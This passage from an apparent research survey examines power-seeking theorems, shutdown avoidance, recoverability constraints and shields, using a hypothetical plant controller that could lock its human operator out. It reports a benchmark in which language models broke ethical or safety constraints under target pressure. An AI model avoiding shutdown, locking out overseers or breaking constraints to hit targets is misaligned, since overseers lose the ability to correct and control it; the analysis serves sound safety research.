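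If a 1% risk of killing is small enough to treat as zero, Ronnie should pull the trigger when enough lives are at stake. Yet if Ronnie knew that the bullet was in chamber 1, the duty not to kill would forbid pulling the trigger, and if Ronnie knew that it was in another chamber, there would be no point in pulling it. An agent that maximises expected value can't choose this way, because an act that is worse in every case is also worse on average.

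Some researchers expect advanced agents to turn into maximisers anyway, because agents that break the rules of expected-value reasoning can make choices that leave them worse off. Barrington replies with a two-part design in which a maximiser proposes actions and a "vetoer" blocks those that carry too much risk of violating a duty. The maximiser learns that blocked proposals bring no reward, so it has no incentive to repeat them. This explains how the constraint could survive training, but the system still maximises within whatever the vetoer permits.

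Hard constraints also face a practical objection. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid an agent from making an omelette, however large the reward. A designer can avoid this by defining the home states so that they don't require unbroken eggs. But the designer then has to decide which losses are acceptable, and Krakovna and colleagues were trying to avoid much of that work.

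### Limits on one's own acts

Moral philosophers drew a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights are "side constraints", which limit what each person may do to others, rather than a goal that everyone should promote by any available means. Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the idea with a sheriff who can execute an innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten other innocent people. A sheriff whose goal is to save as many innocent lives as possible would carry out the execution, but one who treats the right not to be killed as a limit on his actions would not, even though ten people would die.

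Nozick's constraint applies even when the goal of breaking it is to protect the same right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the case of someone who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth. Nozick's constraint forbids killing the fourth person, even though doing so would reduce the number of murders. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) links this to decision-making by describing duty-based moral theories as constraints on the set of actions or policies open to an agent.

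This looks like the distinction between the two uses of recoverability, but the match is imperfect. The condition that the plant stay restorable with probability at least δ counts every way of losing the plant, including mistakes by the operator. It makes the controller answerable for what other people do. Nozick's rights are negative, so they tell people what not to do and don't require them to prevent violations by others. The sheriff would face a dilemma if "protect the innocent from being killed" were a constraint as well, because no available action would satisfy both. A closer counterpart to Nozick's view would tell the controller not to make the plant impossible to restore by its own acts:

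| Instruction | Losses that count | Status of leaving access open |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the chance that the plant stays restorable | All | Never the best policy |
| Keep that chance at or above δ | All | Permitted while the chance is high enough |
| Do not make the plant impossible to restore yourself | Those the controller causes | Always permitted |

Under the last instruction, the operator's mistakes never give the controller a reason to take over, no matter how many periods there are. But the instruction doesn't forbid a lockout, so a designer who wants to rule one out needs another limit, such as "do not remove the operator's access".

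The drawback is that the controller may stand by while the operator ruins the plant. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues more generally that an AI system can follow a standard duty-based morality and still be unsafe. D'Alessandro would put safety first when the two conflict, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but often can't reverse an extreme harm. Anyone who wants recoverability for the same reason will hardly be satisfied with a controller that is blameless but lets the plant be ruined. Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

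The instruction also requires a way to decide which losses the controller caused. That brings back the problem of choosing a baseline, because the answer depends on what would have happened if the controller had done nothing. A controller that has run the plant for years may have no harmless way to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash.

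### How much POWER a reversible move can gain

A mathematical result seems to support the constraint from another direction. If an agent can always undo its last move, then it can't gain or lose much POWER by making that move. Turner and colleagues prove this as Proposition 5.5. Suppose every reward lies between b and c, and that the agent can get from state s to state s′, and from s′ to s, in one step with certainty. Then

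|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the two states differ by at most 0.01.

This is because an agent in s can always move to s′ and then do whatever would have been best from there. The detour delays its plan by one step, which lowers its total reward by at most c − b, the gap between the best and worst possible reward for one step. POWER's conversion to a per-step value multiplies this loss by 1 − γ. The same argument works in the other direction.

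On the eight-state graph, L1 and L2 meet the condition. With uniform random rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, their POWER differs by about 0.0008, well within the limit of 0.01. R1 and Off don't meet it because nothing leads out of Off. Their POWER differs by 1/6 at every discount factor.

A recoverability constraint that required a certain, one-step return from every move would therefore permit only moves that barely change the agent's POWER, so by this measure the agent could hardly seize power in a single move. But designers are likely to use looser constraints, and the limit on the change in POWER rises quickly as the constraint loosens. If the path takes ten steps in each direction, the limit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. For a hundred steps it is about 0.63, which rules out very little. If the return takes one step but succeeds only 95% of the time, the limit is about 0.06.

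A small limit also does little to restrain a maximiser, which will act on a difference of 0.0001 if nothing weighs against it. The proposition shows that a reversible move makes little difference to the agent, but this reduces the pressure only if the agent's selection rule ignores small gains.

The more serious problem is that the measure barely changes when the agent seizes control in a way it could undo. If we ignore accidents at the plant and assume the controller can lock or reopen the operator's access at any time, it can always move between the open and locked states in a single step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller's POWER is almost the same in both states.

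This is correct for what POWER measures, because a controller that can lock the operator out at any moment already has nearly all the power that a lockout would give it. So the operator can't use a small difference in the controller's POWER to judge whether the lockout is harmless. The controller could keep the operator locked out for a year and still be one step away from restoring access.

Measures of reachability can also miss the lockout, just as AG EF can hold when only the agent can bring about the return. Yang and colleagues make this point about relative reachability and attainable utility. An assistant can reduce a bystander's influence over which states occur while all of those states remain accessible, so a measure of accessibility shows no loss. Yang and colleagues' own measure detects this loss because it tracks how much the bystander's actions still affect what happens next.

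One can also calculate POWER for the operator by treating the controller's behaviour as part of the environment. A locked-out operator can't reopen access, so the two states are no longer reachable from each other in one step. Proposition 5.5 therefore doesn't limit how much POWER the operator loses.

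## The view that the pressure survives in any agent that can be redirected

All 1,024 access schedules at the plant pass the ten-period check, so the choice among them has to depend on something other than the constraint, usually a task such as making a certain product or cutting the energy bill. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a reason to expect the pressure to return with the task, even in an agent that maximises nothing. They argue that the 2021 theorem depended on retargetability, not optimality. An agent is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its reward function, redirects it to other outcomes.

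### Six ways to value three outcomes

Their example reduces Pac-Man to a single decision. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible utility functions.

The table compares three ways of choosing. A maximiser takes the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser takes the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually takes the best one, but not always.

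| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann chooser's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Apple | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Cherry | 0.007 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry | 0.993 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Dies | Over 0.999 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Dies | Over 0.999 |

The maximiser dies in the first two rows and survives in the other four. Swapping the values of death and the cherry turns the first row into the third and the second into the fifth. Swapping the values of death and the apple turns the first row into the sixth and the second into the fourth. Each row where the maximiser dies can therefore be matched with two rows where it survives, without using any row twice.

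The minimiser has the opposite preferences, yet it also survives in four of the six rows. The Boltzmann chooser is never certain to do anything, but it is also more likely to survive than to die in four rows. The two-to-one ratio arises because there are two fruits and one ghost, and because the choice moves with the values when they are rearranged. It does not depend on how hard the agent optimises.

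### Theorem 3.6

To state this generally, let A be the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) and B the larger (the two fruits). Let θ be the agent's setting. A setting favours B if the agent is more likely to choose an outcome in B than one in A. As with reward functions, the orbit of θ contains every permutation of its entries.

A decision rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three requirements:

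1. Applied to any setting in the orbit that favours A, each permutation produces a setting that favours B.
2. The new setting belongs to the set of settings under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then holds for every orbit:

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A)

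The proof is by counting. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. The first permutation turns them into k settings that favour B, all different because a permutation can be undone. The second permutation gives another k, and by the third requirement none of these has appeared before. After n permutations there are nk different settings that favour B.

The theorem fails without the third requirement, which is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule under which Pac-Man dies for three of the six orderings and survives for the other three. Either swap turns a fatal ordering into one where Pac-Man survives, but this doesn't make the surviving orderings twice as numerous, because each of them is the partner of two fatal ones.

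The 2021 paper left open whether having more options makes the tendency stronger. Theorem 3.6 shows that it does if the extra options come with extra permutations. On the eight-state graph, Off's reward can be swapped with that of any of the three other states where the agent can stay forever. Avoiding Off therefore gives the highest average reward for at least three-quarters of the variants of any reward function, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half.

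### Rules that ignore their setting

Turner and Tadepalli also describe a "stubborn" decision rule to which the theorem does not apply. It chooses death, the smaller set, whatever the setting. Because no permutation changes that choice, the rule is not retargetable from death to the fruits.

A stubborn agent isn't always an exception, because "retargetable from A to B" also covers some agents that nobody can redirect, as long as they already lean towards B. A rule that always chose the cherry would satisfy the definition, because no setting makes death more likely than survival. So would a rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random and survives two times in three. At the plant, a controller that always locks the operator out would count as retargetable towards the lockout, while one that always leaves access open would be an exception.

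The setting can be something other than a utility function. In another of their examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if the number is 1. Replacing 1 with any of the other five numbers saves him, so he survives under five of the six settings, even though there are still only two fruits.

For agents that do use utilities, Turner and Tadepalli prove a result that covers every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes satisficing, which accepts any option above a threshold. If B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged, then in every orbit of utility functions, those that lead the rule to favor B outnumber those that lead it to favor A by at least n to 1. The theorem therefore still applies if an agent is made less ambitious about expected utility.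 To avoid it, a designer would have to make the agent's choice depend on something else, such as which action it takes or whose permission it has.

Choosing an outcome at random also differs from behaving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that picks a random outcome still takes the steps needed to reach it, which for most outcomes in Pac-Man include staying alive, while an agent that picks each move at random does not prepare in this way.

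### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also consider a case with more than three outcomes, *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts at the top of a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

Turner and Tadepalli first show that the direction of the tendency depends on what the setting rewards. If it assigns a reward to each opening action, at least four times as many settings favour another action as favour "down", because four of the five actions are not "down". If the setting instead rewards later outcomes, and the agent will die unless it opens with "down", most settings favour "down", because most of those outcomes require the agent to be alive. The theorem applies in both cases but gives opposite results for "down". Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over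 actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

The main question is whether the agent leaves the first room. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen after 1,000 steps. Some final screens require leaving the room because they show other rooms, other combinations of items or other scores. These vastly outnumber the rest. The guaranteed ratio in favor of leaving is the number of screens that require it divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If 100,000 screens required leaving and 100 didn't, leaving would be favored by at least 1,000 to 1.

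Designers rarely assign a separate reward to every possible screen. More realistically, they would set four numbers, one for each kind of item in the agent's inventory at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Designers can therefore swap the key's value with any of three others, so the guaranteed ratio is 3 to 1. Since the game is the same as before, the strength of the tendency depends on how people specify tasks as well as on the environment.

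These results are about an ideal maximiser, which would have to search every possible course of play. Real agents learn by trial and error, so Turner and Tadepalli apply the definition to the training process as a whole. Training takes a reward function as its setting and produces a policy, possibly with some randomness. This requires only that a different reward would have led to different behaviour, so the trained policy need not have the reward as its own goal.

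They prove one result about learning, for an agent that chooses among five actions with fixed rewards. In most of its 100 trials, the agent repeats the action that looks best so far, and in a fraction ε it tries another at random. The probability that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% if ε is 0.2. After training, the policy almost always takes the best action, so redirecting the reward redirects the policy, and the ratio is again 4 to 1.

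They ran no new training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but argue from published results that DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, is not retargetable away from the first room. The basic version scored zero in this game, so it never collected even the first key. Since it never encountered a reward for any item, changing the item values could not have changed what it learned. If an algorithm could explore three more rooms, but stayed in the first room for the key because the key was worth more than a sword, swapping the two values would send it out for the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, is probably more retargetable still.

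Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, since an algorithm is impressive partly because it can learn many different tasks. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement-learning agents seemed safe because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. They predicted that sufficiently capable training would produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. This prediction goes well beyond what they proved. Their results cover exact maximisers, other simple decision rules and the five-action learner, and they did not see how to apply these results to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

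### Goals that survive training

Training makes an agent more likely to have some goals than others, which seems to undermine a count over every permutation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, deal with this by counting only the reward functions under which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

The same record can fit several different goals. In the game CoinRun, the designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. The training record fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

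Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. They swap the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of another state that the agent never visited in training. Since neither state appears in the record, the new reward function fits it as well as the old one did. If all rewards are at least 0, the swap also changes the agent's choice:

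- The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly.
- If shutting down is still the better choice, the shutdown reward must be the larger of the two.
- After the swap, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it no longer shuts down.

If n states can take part in such a swap, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n of every n + 1 goals that fit its record. With nine such states, that is at least 90% of those goals.

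This turns a count of goals into a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the record. Krakovna and Kramar assume this, and also that training produces a goal, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. They describe these assumptions as simplifications and call for work on how likely they are to hold. The method carries over to constraints. Theorem 3.6 still applies when the settings are restricted if enough of the swaps stay within the restriction.

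### Redirecting an agent within a fixed constraint

Suppose a verifier enforces a fixed recoverability constraint at the plant while the owners keep giving the controller new tasks. The task is a setting that the owners can change to redirect the controller among the permitted policies. They want this ability because a controller that could do only one thing would be of little use. Turner observes in the dissertation that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. If so, the designer can't rely on the constraint alone, because the flexibility that makes the controller useful also brings back the pressure to seek power.

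The theorem applies to the permitted policies only if the swaps exchange permitted outcomes only with each other. Suppose Pac-Man is forbidden to take the apple, and death is worth 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0. A maximiser dies. Swapping the values of death and the apple lowers death to 5, but the agent still dies because the apple is forbidden and the cherry is worth 0. Only swapping the values of death and the cherry now reliably changes the agent's choice from death to survival. Death ranks above the cherry in three of the six possible orderings and below it in the other three, so survival no longer has a two-to-one advantage.

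A probabilistic constraint makes this condition harder to meet, because each option is then a mixture of outcomes. For example, a plan might end with a finished product in a working plant 96% of the time and a wrecked plant the other 4%. Swapping the finished product with the wreck gives a plan that wrecks the plant 96% of the time, which no sensible constraint would permit, whereas swapping one product for another leaves the risk at 4%. The tasks should therefore differ only in how they value outcomes from which a return is still possible.

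Even then, each plan needs an exact counterpart with the same probabilities. The plant as first described has no such counterparts, because the controller's two actions carry different risks. To apply the theorem, we would have to assume equal risks. A small difference in risk probably matters little to a controller whose tasks give the products very different values, but the theorem doesn't cover approximate counterparts.

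The set of outcomes that the controller reaches by gaining control must also remain the larger one. Suppose the risks are equal, each outcome is certain to follow from some plan, and the operator would veto some of the products. Let A contain the permitted outcomes that the controller can bring about with access open, and let B contain those it can bring about only by locking the operator out. Outcomes it can reach either way belong in A, since they give it no reason for a lockout. If B has n times as many members as A, at least n times as many variants of each task favour the lockout as favour open access. If A has more members than B, the count favours open access instead.

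The definition of recoverability affects which outcomes remain in B. Under AG EF home, a lockout can satisfy the constraint even if only the controller can reverse it. If the constraint instead requires that the operator can always force a return, it forbids any lockout that takes away this ability, so B is empty and no task can lead the controller to choose such a lockout. The controller might still gain control in ways that leave the operator's ability intact, perhaps by becoming the only party that understands how the plant works. If doing so let it reach more permitted outcomes than it otherwise could, the same argument would apply.

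The second requirement of Theorem 3.6 gives the owners another way to weaken the tendency, because the count includes only tasks they might actually set. If they choose from a short list, and the operator would accept the best outcome for every task on it, then no swap within the list leads to a lockout. However, restricting the list makes the controller less flexible. The theorem also compares numbers of settings and doesn't determine what a controller with a particular task will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this point about the retargetability theorem, which covers more decision rules than the 2021 result but still describes tendencies across objectives.

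A controller with a fixed default cannot be redirected as long as the default passes the check. If the default is to leave access open, no change of task can make the controller lock the operator out over ten periods. Over eleven periods, however, open access keeps the plant restorable with probability 0.895, below the threshold of 0.90. The controller then needs another way to choose among the schedules that still pass. If it chooses by task, the owners' choice of task can again lead it to lock the operator out.

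## The view that the theorems do not predict what such agents do

Counting tasks can show that most of them would lead the plant's controller to lock the operator out, but we can use this to predict the controller's behaviour only if the count is evidence about the task it will actually have. Thorstad doubts that it is, and other philosophers have reached partly similar conclusions using their own models. These philosophers mostly asked whether advanced AI would disempower humanity, but their objections apply to any use of the theorems to predict behaviour.

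### From useful power to catastrophic pursuit

The idea in dispute is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same few things useful, such as survival, resources and power. Thorstad finds three claims under this name:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

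Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Gallow similarly writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail.

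Agents can also seek power without being willing to do anything to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, because they may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

This last point offers the plant's operator little reassurance. A controller can lock one person out of a control room without wanting to rule the world. A mild preference is enough if the lockout helps with the task and sacrifices nothing the controller values.

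### Thorstad's objections to the 2021 model

Thorstad objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports the wrong premise. The theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown. That could explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why an AI would try. An agent that wants to keep its options open would not necessarily take all the resources it can, because disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. POWER is also not necessarily dangerous in itself, because it is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want it in order to save the whales.

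Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources, so the theorem doesn't establish it. The plant case requires a smaller step because the lockout is itself the act in question. The argument there needs only the assumption that a lockout lets the controller reach outcomes that the operator would otherwise veto.

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last once designers knew about it. On the eight-state graph, shutdown does badly in the count because it is a single state. Suppose a designer replaces Off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that each stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network.

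Suppose Dreamland has 96 states. Adding the four inner states of the two rooms gives 100 states where the agent could spend its time. Suppose also that their rewards all differ and the agent maximises average reward. In 96% of the variants of the reward function, the highest of the 100 rewards is in Dreamland, so the agent always goes there and stays.

Defenders of the theorem can accept this result, but then designers could remove the danger by adding a harmless dead end with enough states. They can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it requires giving up the assumption that every shuffle of the rewards deserves equal weight, which the original count against shutdown also relied on.

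Dreamland, like the two ways of setting rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge*, shows how much a count depends on which differences between states matter to the agent. Dreamland would also be hard to combine with a recoverability constraint, which would forbid it, like Off, unless the home states included some of Dreamland's states.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is to shuffling an agent's values at all, because an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, with a value of 1, and robbing her, with a value of −100. An agent with these values would help her, even though it would rob her if the two values were swapped.

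Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible arrangements of the values. Helping has the highest value in only 6 of them, and a crime has the highest value in the other 18. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make anyone much more likely to commit one. Whether people commit crimes depends on how they acquire their values, which the theorem doesn't model.

The strength of this objection depends on what one shuffles to produce the variant tasks. Nobody would ask a controller to wreck the plant, so we learn little from variants that reward wrecking it. But owners do switch products, and a controller making red paint this week could easily have been making blue. If the operator would veto some of those products, a count over products covers tasks that the controller might really receive.

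### An agent with random desires

Gallow instead grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely for Sia, a perfectly rational agent. A random number represents how much Sia wants each way the world could turn out. These numbers are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same average.

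In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. This agrees with the tie between a lockout and open access found by counting reward functions directly. With more options, some are more likely than others to come out best, but Sia chooses each of n options with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5% when there are four.

Gallow does find three biases. One is towards options that leave less to chance. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, an option's expected value varies more when its probability is concentrated on a few outcomes, which makes it more likely to be the best option (and also the worst). The measure of concentration is

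‖P‖ = √(sum of the squared probabilities of the outcomes)

For one period at the plant, this is about 0.999 for a lockout and 0.990 for open access, so the lockout leaves slightly less to chance. But the bias affects the choice only if the controller has more than two options, because with only two, it is always equally likely to choose either.

Another bias is towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose Sia can choose freely between prizes a and b later, or can adopt new desires that would make her certain to choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two random values instead of just one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues against the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

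The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In a game with ten prizes, Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If her values for the prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first is her favourite with probability 1/10, so she waits with probability 9/10. Her first move is therefore quite predictable, even though she is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes.

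Gallow argues that this bias towards further choices isn't a bias towards survival or power, though it resembles the tendency that Turner and colleagues describe. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette kills Sia one time in six and otherwise gives her the same choice again. The bias makes her more likely to play. This example depends on the safe option leaving her nothing more to decide. If shutdown ends an agent's choices, the same bias makes the agent more likely to avoid shutdown.

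Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, because they make some choices more likely than others without making any particular choice likely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they still probably won't pick 500,000,000.

### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. The theorems about reward-maximising agents assume rewards that add up over time. Tarsney instead uses a decision tree, so the agent can value final outcomes in any way. The agent chooses the branch at some points in the tree, and the branch is random at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, so a strategy produces a lottery, a probability for each outcome. The more lotteries an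 agent can obtain from its position, the more power it has.

Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with random utilities that favour no outcome in advance. Any assignment of utilities is possible, except that the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose this agent must choose between positions X and Y:

| Lotteries available at X and Y | What the random agent does |
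|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | More likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, away from its edge | Almost certain to choose X |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others, but only after relabelling outcomes | At least as likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie inside X's set, away from its edge, but only after relabelling outcomes | More likely to choose X |

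Survival roughly fits the first row, because an agent that survives can usually produce the same outcome as its own destruction by doing nothing. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore it. However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these comparisons seldom apply exactly. For one period at the plant, each of the controller's actions leads to a single lottery, and no row of the table ranks one above the other.

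Tarsney proves that no better measure of power could fill all the gaps. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected utility for two kinds of agent:

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
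|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent prefers to rule out its one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers to make its one good outcome more likely. Shuffling an agent's utilities among the outcomes can't show which position has more power, because an easily pleased agent is still easily pleased after any shuffle. We need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice.

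### Agents close to absolute power

The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to expected utility. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may have little predictive value for agents in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

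*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also argues that much depends on how easy it would be to take over. It lists what matters to a rational AI considering takeover: how satisfied it would be otherwise, how much it would value the result, how much it dislikes the necessary steps, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. A dislike of the steps works much like a hard constraint. The classic argument for expecting takeover assumes an AI with so many easy routes to power that its constraints will miss at least one. If there are only a few routes, its constraints may block them all. By the same reasoning, a recoverability constraint should restrain a controller more if it has two ways of taking over the plant than if it has thousands.

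Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. If we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so the weaker tendencies in the table may well still hold. A designer who has imposed a constraint knows more than this about the agent, but has to know whether the constraint works.

One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. An operator who vetoes products conflicts with the controller in this way.

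### Goals that come from training

Researchers could respond to Thorstad's objection to shuffled values by counting only the goals that training might produce. Krakovna and Kramar did this in their 2023 proof about shutdown, but they assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's record. Thorstad would object to this assumption too, because an agent that learns values well is not equally likely to acquire a good goal and a terrible goal that both fit its record.

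Their proof also assumes that an agent in a new situation can't get back to any state it visited in training. This conflicts with recoverability, because an agent that satisfies the strict recoverability constraint can always reach a home state. If it visited all the home states during training, it can always get back to a state it visited, so the proof as it stands doesn't apply. This removes one argument that the agent wouldn't accept shutdown, but doesn't show that it would.

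Turner has raised a more basic doubt, which Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge, that a trained agent may not learn to pursue its training reward at all. Reward changes an agent during training by strengthening whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. A controller that earns reward for finished products might learn to aim for products, or for something that usually accompanied them, or it might just acquire habits that worked. A theorem about policies that are optimal for the reward would then be little help in predicting what the controller does. The doubt applies less to the result about retargetable training, because that result doesn't assume that the agent pursues its reward.

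The same doubt applies to constraints. If rewarding an agent for making products doesn't necessarily make it want reward, then penalizing it for breaking a rule doesn't necessarily make it treat the rule as binding.

So the sceptics' case doesn't establish that a constrained agent is safe. If all their objections succeed, the theorems give no reason to expect the plant's controller to lock the operator out, but also no reason to expect it to leave access open. The claim that a constraint leaves the controller indifferent is also about an idealised agent with no aim beyond passing the check. A trained controller might have other aims, or habits that happen to include locking the operator out.

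The sceptics mostly recognise this. Gallow calls for empirical work on the desires future AI systems are likely to have, and Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### Instructed limits and enforced limits

Thorstad's optimism about training rests partly on how well language models understand moral limits. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a model can answer such a question correctly and still violate a moral limit when carrying out a task.

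Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 language models on multi-step tasks. Each task tied the model's performance to a target figure, and pressure to reach it could lead the model to break ethical, legal or safety constraints. One version of each task explicitly instructed the model to achieve the result, while the other applied pressure only through the target, so a violation there was more clearly the model's own choice.

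The models broke constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least 25%. Many models from 2025 therefore traded compliance with a constraint for better performance. One model had no violations, so this isn't inevitable, at least in these scenarios. The scenarios put the models under strong pressure by design, so the figures don't estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use. They also don't measure power-seeking, since a model can break a constraint to reach a target without gaining lasting control.

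An instruction to keep the plant recoverable would be a limit of this kind. The model receives it as part of its task, and whether the model follows it depends on what it learned in training. The verifier in guaranteed safe AI enforces a limit from outside the policy, so a plan that fails the check won't run even if the policy gives the limit no weight.

Suppose a model breaks the limit in 62.8% of its plans, and the verifier catches 99% of those and passes every acceptable plan. If the model submits fresh plans until one passes, about 1.7% of the plans that run will break the limit. That is a large improvement, but it depends on the model not learning which violations the verifier misses.

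The verifier also enforces only what is in the specification. A lockout meets the plant's ten-period threshold, so even a perfect verifier would allow it.

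## Shields and planners that maximise a task reward within the constraint

Whether the controller chooses a lockout that the verifier allows depends on its selection rule. Most engineered systems choose the permitted policy with the highest task reward. They usually enforce the constraint with either a shield or a constrained planner. A shield sits between the agent and its environment and blocks any action after which it could no longer guarantee the safety condition. A constrained planner includes the condition in the calculation that selects the policy. Researchers developed both mainly for robots and machinery, where they wanted to rule out disasters while otherwise restricting the agent as little as possible.

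### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues added shields to agents that learn by trial and error. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or not. Once switched, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy, and the shield has to stop the tank from overflowing or running dry.

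To build the shield, a computer solves a game between the controller and an opponent that stands for everything the controller doesn't decide. In each round, the opponent chooses what the water does, within the limits above, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The controller wins if the tank never overflows or runs dry. The computer starts with every state in which the tank hasn't overflowed or run dry. It deletes any state where the opponent has a move that the controller can't answer without leaving the set, and repeats this until no such states remain. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in that region.

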